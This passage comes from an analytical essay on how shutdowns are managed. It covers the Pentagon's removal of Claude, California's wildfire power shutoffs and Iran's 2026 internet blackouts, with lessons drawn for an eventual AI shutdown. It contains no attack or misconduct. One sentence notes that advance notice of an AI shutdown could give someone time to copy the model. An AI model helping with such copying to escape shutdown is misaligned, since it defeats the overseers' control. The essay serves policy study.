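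An authority that announces a shutdown six months ahead may therefore give some users less than two months of useful warning. Users at the end of a long chain of suppliers are likely to get the least warning, unless the authority publishes the full instructions itself.

### The work of removal

Claude mainly sorted through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarized them and pointed out patterns, according to CBS News' source. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, described it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an independent agent, and said it couldn't fire a weapon. A source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on secure military networks, said replacing one model with another was simple. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, which quoted both of them, concluded that it was harder to deal with everything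 people had built around the model.

The Pentagon first had to find out where it was using Claude. Contractors had to search their own systems, including software from suppliers that might rely on Claude, and fill in an online form. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that most suppliers would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. For example, they might have to check for open-source code that Anthropic had written, even though such code could keep working if Claude were switched off. The Pentagon was trying to remove a company as well as a model, so its search was broader than an ordinary AI shutdown would require.

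Staff then had to rebuild the prompts (instructions to the model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) they had created with Claude. Air Force Times reported in March that developers were frustrated because moving to another company's agents would mean losing the ones they had built to search huge amounts of data. This doesn't fit very well with Kahn's description of Claude as a chatbot. Perhaps she was thinking of the classified networks, where the rules were tighter, and the developers worked elsewhere.

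Maven Smart Systems, Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence from many sources and choosing targets, was probably the hardest system to remove Claude from. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that many of its prompts and workflows had come from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. One said Palantir would have to replace Claude and also rebuild parts of its own software. Reuters could not establish how long this would take (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic tools in use in the Iran war (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

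A replacement also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said installing Microsoft Office could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe and had helped the military adopt chatbots, estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

Finally, staff had to learn what kinds of mistakes the new model made. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which of its answers to double-check, but another model may get different ones wrong. Kahn worried that staff would trust the replacement too much at first because they would be looking for Claude's mistakes. The people who had put the most effort into learning Claude would have the most to relearn. Six months' notice helps with this only if staff can try the replacement before they lose Claude.

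### Excel and delay

Some staff stopped using Claude before they had a good replacement. An official told Air Force Times that people were doing some of Claude's old tasks by hand, such as searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. This fallback was slower, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The official considered the change wasteful but said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

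Others delayed. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to build new workflows. Each one would have made Claude harder to remove later. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to phase Claude out as slowly as possible, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the six months were up. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to a rival and removing Claude in a way that was easy to reverse.

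It could be sensible for a single agency to wait, because replacing Claude cost money that a settlement would have wasted. There were also reasons to expect a reversal. The government had settled its separate dispute with Anthropic over Fable 5 in less than three weeks. In early September, comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led a senior Pentagon official to say publicly that the ban still stood, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

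The courts also disagreed with each other, though they were ruling on separate designations made under different laws. On 27 August, the day the original six months ran out, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently blocked the supply chain designation as unlawful retaliation, according to news reports quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon carried on removing Claude under the other designation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

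Delay was much riskier for companies that depended on military contracts than for officials, because the companies could lose their main customer. Within days of the ban, ten defence companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped relying on Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

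A long warning period gives users time to prepare, but they may spend it hoping that the shutdown will never happen. An emergency shutdown doesn't have this problem. To get users to prepare, an authority needs to convince them that the deadline is real, perhaps by setting earlier deadlines for parts of the work and checking that users meet them. Moving the final date, as the Pentagon did, probably makes people less likely to believe the next one.

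### What happened by the deadline

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other companies' models. He said Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago" and the rest would move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had therefore missed both its earlier deadlines. In early October it said its use of Claude had ended, so it either met the final deadline or missed it by a few days.

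This was still much faster than Saunders's estimate of twelve to eighteen months, which from March 2026 would have meant finishing between March and September 2027. His estimate was for replacing a whole system, whereas Palantir kept Maven and changed the model inside it, which may have needed less checking. The Pentagon also treated the move as urgent and may have shortened the usual approvals. If so, some of the time saved may have come from less thorough security checks, but no public evidence settles this.

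Michael's figure also needs caution, because he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to present the removal as a success. He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or work, and a count of systems could reach 90% while the most difficult ones still used Claude. He had already put the figure at over 90% in an earlier interview with Breitbart, quoted by Harici. He was speaking loosely both times, so this doesn't prove that progress had stopped, but the last tenth would normally take longest.

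His account of Maven is hard to check. In March Stanley expected that the transition would not begin for more than a month, and on 8 June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Maven could have moved before the other systems or during the summer, and either would be impressive for software that Palantir had to partly rebuild. But "moved" might only mean that Maven no longer sent requests to Claude, with some of the old workflows still missing.

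According to Michael, Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. In March a contractor had told Air Force Times that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts could be right, because AI companies release better models every few months and the substitutes probably improved a lot during the phase-out. A user who waited from March until August would have had a better replacement, which is another reason delay wasn't always foolish.

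One official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, where staff couldn't build agents or connect a model to their email, and didn't say that the new models were worse. Much of a model's value seems to depend on what people can connect it to, so an equally capable substitute may be much less useful until someone rebuilds those connections.

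### What the warning was worth

The biggest benefit of the warning was that the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it built the replacement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude's work is worth 100 a day, manual work can cover 60% of it, and building and approving a replacement takes 150 days. If Claude stops without warning, users lose 40 a day for 150 days, or 6,000. With 180 days' warning, they can finish the replacement before the deadline and lose only the cost of building it, which they would have to pay either way.

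| Invented case | Days without a replacement | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 150 | 6,000 |
| 54 days' warning | 96 | 3,840 |
| 180 days' warning, but users wait 90 days before starting | 60 | 2,400 |
| 180 days' warning, and users start at once | 0 | 0 |

Waiting 90 days hurts users here only because Claude is shut off on the planned date. The Pentagon moved its date and allowed exemptions, so users who were late could hope to keep Claude longer. This made delay less risky for them and slowed the shutdown. An authority can allow this flexibility when a few more weeks of use do little harm.

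The Pentagon evidently thought it could wait, since it called Claude an unacceptable risk in March and went on using it in a war. Judge Lin said at a hearing that if officials were worried about the chain of command, they could simply have stopped using Claude. Her point was that the government seemed to be punishing Anthropic. But stopping at once would also have deprived the military of a tool it was relying on in combat. If a model were likely to cause a disaster within weeks, an authority would have to accept the losses in the table's first row, or stop the most dangerous uses immediately and phase out the others.

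The Pentagon missed the first two deadlines, but six months might have been technically long enough if orders had been passed on promptly and the search for hidden uses had started early. Instead, Davies restarted the clock, the Air Force took weeks to pass on a short order, and some staff delayed on purpose. The search depended on contractors' reports, which the research laboratory didn't expect until August. Large organizations rarely pass on orders promptly, so anyone planning a shutdown should probably expect similar delays.

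The removal was also much easier than going without AI would have been, because the Pentagon could move the work to other companies' models. Before the dispute, Anthropic had been the only AI company cleared for classified use, but xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms by the time of the ban. OpenAI reached an agreement on the evening of 27 February, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Palantir could keep most of Maven and connect it to another model. Staff could still use what they had learned about working with a chatbot, even if they had to learn a new one's faults.

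If every provider had to shut down, users would have no other model to switch to. In the invented example, they would lose 40 a day from the deadline onwards, or 14,600 in the first year, however early they started preparing, unless they improved the manual work or found a fallback that used no advanced model. They would need to hire people, bring back older software and change what they tried to do, and the Pentagon's change of supplier provides little evidence about how long that takes. The return to Excel is more relevant, but it was a stopgap for some tasks, and the people using it could expect another model to arrive.

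Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. The Pentagon now uses several, so it should be easier to remove the next supplier. But its dependence on AI in general may be growing. Another official told Vincent that staff had to run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office.

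## Announced power cuts in California

California's electricity companies turn off power lines in dry, windy weather to stop their own equipment from starting wildfires. They usually give a day or two's notice. The Pentagon could replace Claude with other companies' models, but these customers can't switch to another grid and have to rely on fallbacks such as batteries and generators. The cuts are therefore a good test of how much a short warning helps by itself.

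### Why utilities cut the power

Strong wind can knock down a live power line or blow a branch onto one, and either can set dry vegetation alight. Between 2016 and 2020, power lines caused six of California's 20 most destructive wildfires, according to *Beneath the smoke*, an article on the health effects of the Los Angeles fires. When a utility cuts power as a precaution against such fires, the cut is called a Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS). The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the utilities, issued its first guidance on these shutoffs in 2012 and strengthened it in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021, according to its *Evolution of PSPS Guidelines*.

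The utility decides when to cut the power. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, considers humidity, forecast winds and how dry the vegetation is, according to *Your Guide to Public Safety Power Shutoffs*. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires utilities to treat a shutoff as a last resort and to weigh the lower fire risk against the harm to customers, but it hasn't set a fixed trigger. In 2012 it refused to ban one utility from cutting power at wind speeds below 91 mph, because lines might come down in weaker winds. CPUC's *Staff's Unofficial Compendium of Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Guidelines and Rules* (2022) explains that the commission reviews shutoffs only afterwards. In 2021 the commission said it had never reviewed whether a decision to call one was reasonable.

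PG&E aims to notify customers by phone, text or email two days before a shutoff, one day before, and again one to four hours before (PG&E's *PSPS Event Notifications* (2026)). It promises this only "when possible", because the forecast can change.

After the wind drops, crews have to check the lines for damage before restoring power, because switching on a broken line could start the fire that the shutoff was meant to prevent. In October 2019 the CPUC's president, Marybel Batjer, told PG&E to aim to restore power within 12 hours, according to ABC7 News' *California Public Utilities Commission sanctions PG&E over power outages* (2019).

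### October 2019

Batjer was responding to the first of three large shutoffs that PG&E carried out that autumn. At the peak, about 975,000 customers in 38 counties had no power, and many of them went without it for nearly a week. A customer here is an account, so the number of people was higher. PG&E gave these figures to the regulator:

| Shutoff in 2019 | Customers cut off | Customers PG&E failed to warn | Medical customers among them |
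|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 October | 735,400 | 22,000 | 600 |
| 23–25 October | 178,800 | 2,100 | 20 |
| 26 October – 1 November | 967,700 | 25,900 | 500 |

The last column counts people in PG&E's Medical Baseline programme, which is for customers who need electricity for medical reasons. PG&E called and texted them repeatedly and visited their homes if they didn't respond, but still failed to reach about 1,100 of them.

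PG&E said it had warned more than 97% of the customers it cut off. In CPUC's *Presiding Officer's Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2021), a judge replied that the 50,000 it had not warned were still a lot of people. PG&E blamed missing contact details for over 40% of the failed warnings. It had known since September that it lacked details for up to 5% of its customers, but it had planned home visits only for those with medical needs.

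Many of the customers who did get a warning couldn't find out much more. PG&E's messages sent them to its website, which was down or barely working for most of the first shutoff. PG&E hadn't tested some of its servers, and later agreed that it hadn't adequately anticipated the traffic, most of which came from its own customers. Its call centres did much better, answering calls within ten seconds on average even though volume rose to as much as five times the normal level.

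Local governments also received inaccurate or late information. PG&E's maps exaggerated the affected area by up to 20%, so cities wasted time preparing buildings that would not lose power. San José initially received the data for Bakersfield. It also had staff ready to knock on the doors of medical customers PG&E couldn't reach, but learned who those customers were only half an hour before the shutoff.

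The judge set a penalty of $106 million. PG&E had already given customers $86 million in bill credits, which left $20 million to pay.

### What the shutoffs cost

The judge's decision gives figures for only part of the total loss. Santa Rosa said it had spent about $1.8 million responding to the year's shutoffs, and Sonoma County $1.6 million. San José reported more than $1 million in costs, plus $1.2 million in staff time.

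Losses to businesses are harder to estimate. About 160,300 small and medium businesses lost power, many of them more than once. By September 2020, commercial customers had filed 367 claims worth $6.1 million in total. Multiplying the median claim of about $2,700 by 160,300 gives $433 million. A few much larger claims raise the average to about $16,700, which would put the total at $2.7 billion. Neither estimate is reliable, because businesses that lost little probably didn't bother to claim, and some customers probably spent their money in the next town or a week later.

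PG&E itself lost very little. It estimated its unsold electricity for all of 2019 at $13.8 million, less than 0.1% of its authorized revenue that year. The rules at the time also let it recover such shortfalls from customers.

### Which losses a warning prevents

If someone had compared the losses of the 50,000 customers who got no notice with those of similar customers who had been warned, the difference would have directly measured the value of the warning. PG&E argued that there was no evidence that the missed notices had harmed anyone. The judge disagreed and listed spoiled food and medicine, lost sales, hotel bills and generators, but a well-announced shutoff would have caused many of these losses too. The judge also said that better preparation by PG&E could have avoided the local governments' costs. That seems too strong, because a city has to look after people without power however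 much notice it gets.

Researchers can also measure the value of notice by asking businesses what the same power cut would cost them with and without a warning. The answer depends heavily on the kind of business and the length of the cut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory suffers damage of 80 if its machines stop suddenly, and loses output worth 20 on each day without power. A restaurant loses 10 in spoiled food and 30 a day in sales. With two days' notice, the factory can stop its machines safely and the restaurant can use up its food, but neither can avoid the daily losses.

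| Invented case | Loss without warning | Loss with warning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, 3 days | 140 | 60 | 57% |
| Factory, 30 days | 680 | 600 | 12% |
| Restaurant, 3 days | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| Restaurant, 30 days | 910 | 900 | 1% |

A survey about three-day cuts could therefore greatly overstate the percentage of losses that the same warning would prevent in a month-long cut. In the loss formula, two days' notice reduces the initial damage but hardly changes the share of daily work left uncovered. Users generally need weeks or months to reduce that share, as the Pentagon did by moving its work to other models.

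The factory example resembles a real case. A group of large industrial customers told the regulator that two of its members had not been properly notified of the first shutoff. PG&E said it had called one of them; the call lasted 12 seconds. The group said that a sudden loss of power at such sites could cause explosions or release dangerous materials. No accident happened, but one of the companies shut down its plant at its own expense to avoid one.

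People who depend on medical equipment can gain a lot from a warning, but only if they have somewhere to go or a large enough backup power supply. An oxygen concentrator, a machine that many people with lung disease use to breathe, often has a battery that lasts three or four hours. The median shutoff from 2013 to 2019 lasted 86 hours. A patient with two days' notice can charge the battery, but will still need a generator or a bed in a place with power.

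In *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization*, Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues (2026) studied emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions among Californian adults. For each visit, they checked whether the patient's zip code had a planned power shutoff that day, and compared this with the same weekday in the other weeks of that month. Each patient is compared with themselves, so differences in age or general health can't explain the result. When a shutoff affected more than 593 customers in a zip code, the odds of a visit were 6% higher for breathing problems and 29% higher for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The researchers found no effect on visits for heart or psychiatric problems.

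Utilities had warned nearly everyone about these shutoffs, at least in October 2019, so most of this harm happened despite the warnings. The study can't show how much harm the warnings prevented, because it didn't include any unannounced cuts. Most studies of ordinary outages in New York and Florida have also found more visits for breathing problems. This is weak evidence that warnings make little difference to this kind of harm, because shutoffs tend to last longer than ordinary outages and the places differ.

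Wilner and colleagues also found no clear link between the number of hours without power and hospital visits. This could be because most of the trouble comes when the first battery runs out. Or the data may have been too rough to show a link, since the researchers knew each patient's zip code but not whether the patient's home had lost power.

### How the programme has changed

In June 2021 the regulator ruled on how the state's three largest private utilities had handled the 2019 shutoffs. It barred them from charging customers for electricity left unsold during future shutoffs until they showed they had become better at weighing the harm to the public (CPUC (2021)). New rules that month also required a realistic practice shutoff every year, places where people can charge medical devices, and annual surveys of vulnerable customers.

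PG&E's shutoffs have been smaller since 2019. Its estimate of unsold electricity fell from $13.8 million in 2019 to $4.9 million in 2020. In mid-October 2026 it cut off nearly 70,000 customers (CBS News, *Nearly 70,000 PG&E customers lose power across California amid fire concerns*, 2026), about 7% of the 2019 peak. On 13 October it had sent two-day notices to about 30,000 customers in 22 counties (PG&E, 2026). The area may have grown as the forecast changed, or PG&E may have notified the other customers separately.

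Some of the decline may be due to favorable weather, and it hasn't happened everywhere. Millions of people in Southern California lost power in January 2025, many of them because of shutoffs, according to *Beneath the smoke*. Utilities also use "fast-trip" settings, which cut the power automatically as soon as a line develops a fault. These can prevent fires without a planned shutoff, but customers get no warning. The regulator now requires large utilities to report the two kinds of outage separately, according to RCRC, an association of rural counties. Without separate figures, a fall in announced shutoffs could hide a rise in unannounced outages.

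Utilities have mostly shut off power in the right places. Only 7.6% of the circuits they shut off between 2018 and 2023 were entirely outside the areas of high fire threat, according to *System and sub-system energy resilience during public safety power shutoffs* (2024). The paper also notes that making the grid as a whole safer can conflict with each customer's wish for a continuous supply.

### Visible costs and invisible fires

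A shutoff causes visible losses, such as closed shops and spoiled food, but nobody can identify the houses that would have burned without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each shutoff costs the public 100 and that one in 20 prevents a fire that would have cost 10,000. Twenty shutoffs would then cost 2,000 and save 10,000. But the public would see 20 power cuts and no fire, and might reasonably question whether the shutoffs were needed.

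The public would see the same thing if the utility were being far too cautious. If only one shutoff in 200 prevented a fire, the utility would be spending 20,000 to save 10,000. Before restoring power, crews can count the broken lines and fallen branches, some of which would probably have caused sparks. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't show how many of the sparks would have become large fires.

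The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2021) found that the utilities had largely failed to identify even obvious risks of cutting power, such as those to schoolchildren and people who rely on medical equipment, let alone weigh them against the danger of fire. The consumer group TURN had asked PG&E and San Diego Gas & Electric for their analysis and concluded that neither had done any. The commission thought that the failure to weigh these risks might have led to more shutoffs than necessary.

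PG&E had good financial reason to cut power as a precaution, because under the old rules a shutoff cost it almost no revenue, while a fire could be very expensive. The Kincade fire started in its territory in October 2019, burned more than 77,000 acres and destroyed about 374 buildings. According to CPUC, PG&E's shareholders later bore $125 million under a settlement over violations related to how the fire started. Under the 2021 ruling, shutoffs cost the utilities some money, but PG&E would give up only about $14 million even in a year like 2019.

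A utility can also be blamed for leaving the power on. Wilner and colleagues note that PG&E's lines caused the Dixie fire, the second largest in California's history, and that Southern California Edison's equipment is suspected of causing the deadly Eaton fire. They say neither utility had called a shutoff in those cases. An authority deciding whether to switch off an AI model could likewise be criticized for either choice. It could at least write down beforehand what harm it expects the shutdown to prevent, how likely that harm is, and what harm the shutdown itself would cause, which the utilities failed to do in 2019.

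### How electricity differs from AI

Losing electricity is usually worse than losing AI, because it also stops fridges, medical equipment and eventually phones. But people have had a long time to develop fallbacks for power cuts, and anyone can buy a generator. Many organizations have no equally simple backup for an AI model.

Power cuts are also local. A family can drive to a relative's house or a hotel that still has power, and crews and supplies can come in from outside. If every AI provider shut down worldwide, nobody could get help from a place where AI was still running.

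The wind also dies down within days, so customers know roughly when the danger will be over, even if repairs take longer. An AI shutdown could be open-ended.

Finally, two days' notice of an AI shutdown could give somebody time to copy the model, whereas warning people about the wind doesn't make the wind more dangerous.

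## Iran's internet shutdowns of 2026

Iran's government cut about 90 million people off from the global internet twice in 2026, for nearly three weeks in January and then for 87 days from 28 February, during a war with the United States and Israel. The authorities set no date for ending the wartime shutdown, whereas California's utilities restore power within days of the wind dropping. Switching providers didn't help, because the government had cut them all off.

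The January shutdown helped the government conceal the killing of thousands of protesters, so it is not an example to follow. But few other cases show what happens when a whole country loses a service for months.

### How the authorities cut and restored access

Cloudflare (2026) measured the traffic reaching its network from Iran. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) gives the figure for traffic after internet access returned in January.

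| | January shutdown | Wartime shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic collapses | 8 January, about 8 p.m. in Tehran | 28 February, about 10:30 a.m. |
| Main return | 27 January | 26 May |
| Traffic during the shutdown | Near zero | Well under 1% of earlier levels |
| Traffic soon after the return | About 25% of the earlier level | 40% of the year's peak |

Other sources count the days differently. Aceto and colleagues count ten days for the January shutdown, ending it on the 18th, when a little traffic briefly returned. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) gives 21 days. For the wartime shutdown, NetBlocks, a London organization that monitors internet access, counted 2,093 hours, or just over 87 days, according to Dovhaniuk's *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*.

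The government could cut off every provider at once because most international traffic passes through a single state-owned company. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) that the company left most Iranian addresses listed in the internet's global routing tables but discarded the traffic. By late March, only about 10,000 Iranian machines were visible from abroad, roughly 1% of the number at the start of January.

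Access was also restored by central order, which President Masoud Pezeshkian gave on 25 May, and connections began to return the next day, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran partially restores internet after 88-day blackout* (2026). How much came back is less clear. Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reported that NetBlocks put connectivity at 86% of its earlier level, while the analysis firm Kentik put traffic at about 40%. NetBlocks measured whether devices could connect, and Kentik measured how much data they moved. Filterwatch (2026), which studies internet rights in Iran, argued that the authorities had reopened the gateways but kept capacity low, so automated monitors could exaggerate the recovery.

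Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found an even larger distortion. Scans after connectivity returned showed 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before the shutdowns, but most of the increase came from false replies generated at the gateway. An outside observer who tests only whether an AI service responds could make a similar mistake about whether it is off or back on.

A month after internet access returned, users told Habibinia (2026), in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, that it had become even slower. By September, the authorities had restored access to what it was before the latest restrictions, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*.

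### What the shutdowns were for

Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began on 28 December 2025 and spread to every province. On the evening of 8 January the government cut internet, mobile and landline connections. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) cites credible reports that violence and deaths rose sharply soon afterwards, and finds that the shutdown concealed the increase. An official Iranian body put the number killed at 3,117. A human rights organization that the UN investigators considered credible estimated that more than 7,000 people were killed, including up to 6,500 protesters.

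Iran's foreign minister said the January shutdown was a response to "terrorist operations" launched from abroad, according to Modern Ghana's *Inside Iran’s new two-tier internet access, as blackout drags on*. In *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, Sato (2026), concluded that the government was deliberately using communications as a tool of repression. The shutdown disrupted access to emergency services, and many families couldn't find out for days what had happened to injured or detained relatives.

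The authorities called the later shutdown a wartime necessity. Human Rights Watch accepted that restricting communications can serve a legitimate military purpose, such as stopping enemy forces from coordinating attacks, but concluded that cutting off the whole population was disproportionate and couldn't be justified under international law. Civilians needed to know where the strikes were and how to reach medical care safely. The military argument weakened further after a ceasefire on 8 April, but the shutdown continued for nearly seven more weeks.

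A government spokeswoman said the internet would return to normal "once the shadow of war is gone", according to Gulf News' *Selective web access leaves most Iranians offline as elites log back on*. That gave businesses very little to plan around, whereas users of China's chatbots knew the exam-day suspensions would end within hours.

### The domestic network

Since the early 2010s Iran has been building the National Information Network, a domestic network that can run without the global internet. In January the authorities initially cut parts of this network too. During the wartime shutdown they kept it on, so people could still use state websites, essential services and Iranian apps.

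One of these apps, Bale, offers messaging and banking. The Star's *Iran businesses buckle under strain of record Internet shutdown* (2026) quoted the head of another, Soroush Plus, as saying that it gained more than nine million new users in the two months to 30 April. Iranian messaging apps don't have end-to-end encryption, so their operators and the authorities can read what people write. In the Associated Press' *Iran's monthslong internet shutdown is crushing businesses* (2026), a gamer in Isfahan said that the domestic network was slow, insecure and full of bugs, but that people had no other option.

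The network was a poor fallback for most users, but it let the government keep its own services running while everyone else was cut off. Without it, the authorities would probably have found it much harder to continue the shutdown for 87 days. A prepared fallback makes a long shutdown less harmful, but it also reduces the pressure on whoever ordered the shutdown to end it.

### Exemptions and workarounds

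Senior officials had special SIM cards that gave them access to the global internet. In March the government's spokeswoman said it was allowing access only to people who could "get the voice out", according to SBS. These included news agencies and figures linked to the state.

Businesses wanted access too. After the January shutdown, digital companies had met officials to discuss keeping commercial users online in future, which led to a paid service called Internet Pro. ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) reports that state-backed telecoms companies began offering it in April, and that Iran's Chamber of Commerce said 91,000 commercial cardholders would receive invitations to register. The SIM cards cost up to about $100, according to The Star, and applicants had to prove they worked in an eligible profession.

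Internet Pro solved only part of the problem. RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* reports that a spokesman for Iran's shopkeepers and tradespeople pointed out that a seller with access gains nothing if the customers are offline. Iran International's *Iran designers reject ‘discriminatory’ tiered internet access* (2026) reports that the Iranian graphic designers' society said its members needed the internet but refused to apply on their behalf, calling the scheme discriminatory.

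An exemption from an AI shutdown would be more useful to its recipient than an exemption from an internet shutdown, because a hospital can use a model even if its patients can't. But other users would probably soon ask for one too, and if the model was dangerous, each exemption would bring back some of the danger.

Some Iranians kept outside access without permission, but nobody seems to have a reliable count. The traffic figures suggest that few did, although they probably miss satellite connections, which bypass the state's gateway. State media regularly reported arrests for using illegal VPNs or satellite equipment. Tehran residents sometimes paid $7.50 per gigabyte for access, about a hundred times the price after the shutdown ended.

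More people seem to have got around the shutdown as the weeks passed. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reported that Iranian Bitcoin activity rose from about 20% of its usual level at the start of the wartime shutdown to more than 75% by the end. Exempted businesses could account for some of this rise, and the data can't show whether ordinary households could reach their money. An outage of a few hours would end before most of these users had found a workaround.

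### How the losses built up

In January the government itself said that many online businesses couldn't survive more than three weeks offline, according to SBS. A business can often get through a short interruption on its savings, but they eventually run out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop sells 100 a day and spends 80 on rent, wages and materials. A shutdown cuts its sales to 20 and its costs stay the same, so it loses 60 a day and savings of 1,200 last for 20 days. It would easily survive a three-day outage. In an 87-day shutdown it closes after day 20, and the owner may then need another 100 days after the internet returns to find staff and customers again:

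| Period | Days | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| Shop open, with few orders | 20 | 1,600 |
| Shop closed during the shutdown | 67 | 6,700 |
| Shop closed after the internet returns | 100 | 10,000 |

The shop loses 18,300 in total, more than half of it after the shutdown ends. Multiplying the first day's loss of 80 by 87 days gives only 6,960. The country as a whole would lose less than the shop, because some customers would buy elsewhere and some staff would find other work.

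Many real businesses had reached this point by late April. Amen Khademi, a fashion designer in Tehran with more than 30,000 Instagram followers, told the Associated Press that she hadn't made a sale in months. Monireh Pishgahi had closed her tailoring business, which had depended on the internet indirectly because it supplied three online shops. She had laid off her five employees and started selling accessories on the street.

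Small sellers seem to have suffered most. Sato reported that small and medium-sized businesses relying on online platforms lost up to 80 or 90% of their revenue in the January shutdown. Digikala, a large Iranian online retailer, laid off about 3% of its workforce during the wartime shutdown. These figures measure different things, but a large retailer with its own website could probably still reach many customers over the domestic network, unlike a shop that sold only through Instagram.

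Many of the people running such shops were women working from home. RFE/RL's *Women Bear The Brunt Of Iran's Internet Blackout* described a village cook whose Instagram sales had fallen almost to zero after five years of building up customers. Women made about a third of unemployment insurance claims over 40 days in the spring, although only 18% of Iranian women are in the workforce. Most informal workers have no insurance, so they are not counted in these claims.

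The losses continued after access returned. The gamer in Isfahan told the Associated Press that his audience had shrunk because the platforms' algorithms no longer recommended him. He said that many others who made a living from online videos had changed jobs or sold their equipment. Short outages give almost no information about these losses, because few people give up a career after losing internet access for a few hours.

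The effects of the shutdown are hard to separate from those of the war. Iran was also suffering from air strikes, a US blockade of its ports and a collapsing currency. A deputy labour minister said the war had destroyed a million jobs, but didn't say how many of them were lost because of the shutdown.

### Estimates of the cost

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, who put direct losses at $30–40 million a day. He thought indirect losses were about as large, for a total of $70–80 million. The Associated Press reported that indirect losses were twice the direct ones, which would make the total much higher.

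Other estimates of the direct loss look similar. In January the communications ministry gave a figure equivalent to $32–38 million a day, depending on the exchange rate, but didn't explain how it had calculated this. The fact-checking group Factnameh used a simple formula, which ASL19 published:

daily loss = digital economy's share of GDP × daily GDP

If the digital economy is 4% of a daily GDP of $1,016 million, the formula gives a loss of about $41 million a day. But that is the value of the whole digital economy, and only part of it may have stopped, since businesses that used the domestic network presumably kept some of their sales. The formula also leaves out losses outside the digital economy, such as those from Pishgahi's tailoring.

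These calculations are easy to get wrong. An earlier factnameh article, *What Is the Impact of Internet Shutdowns on Iran's Economy?*, valued Iran's digital economy at $19.1 million a day, although its own inputs give $40–52 million. 6.5% of the GDP it used is $19.1 billion a year, so the article seems to have mixed up its units.

NetBlocks' online calculator for such estimates, the *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, uses public economic data and methods from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and CIPESA, an African technology policy group. NetBlocks describes the results as "rough estimates". The Brookings method was meant for short shutdowns, according to Advocacy Assembly's *Unveiling the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*.

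The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* reported that NetBlocks put Iran's losses in January at just over $37 million a day. In May, after about 70 days of the wartime shutdown, NetBlocks estimated a total of $2.6 billion. That is almost exactly 70 times the January figure, so it seems to have assumed that every day cost the same. At that rate, the whole shutdown would have cost about $3.2 billion, or a little under 1% of Iran's annual GDP. This would be too low if many businesses closed permanently, and too high if people moved enough of their work to Iranian apps.

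Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem (2024) warned that broad estimates based on GDP may be misleading, and proposed estimating the effects of shutdowns on outcomes such as output and employment statistically. This should work better where researchers can find a similar place that stayed online. The economists who studied Italy's ChatGPT ban could compare Italians with people in France, but no country comparable to Iran went through the same war and kept its internet.

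### An internet shutdown and an AI shutdown

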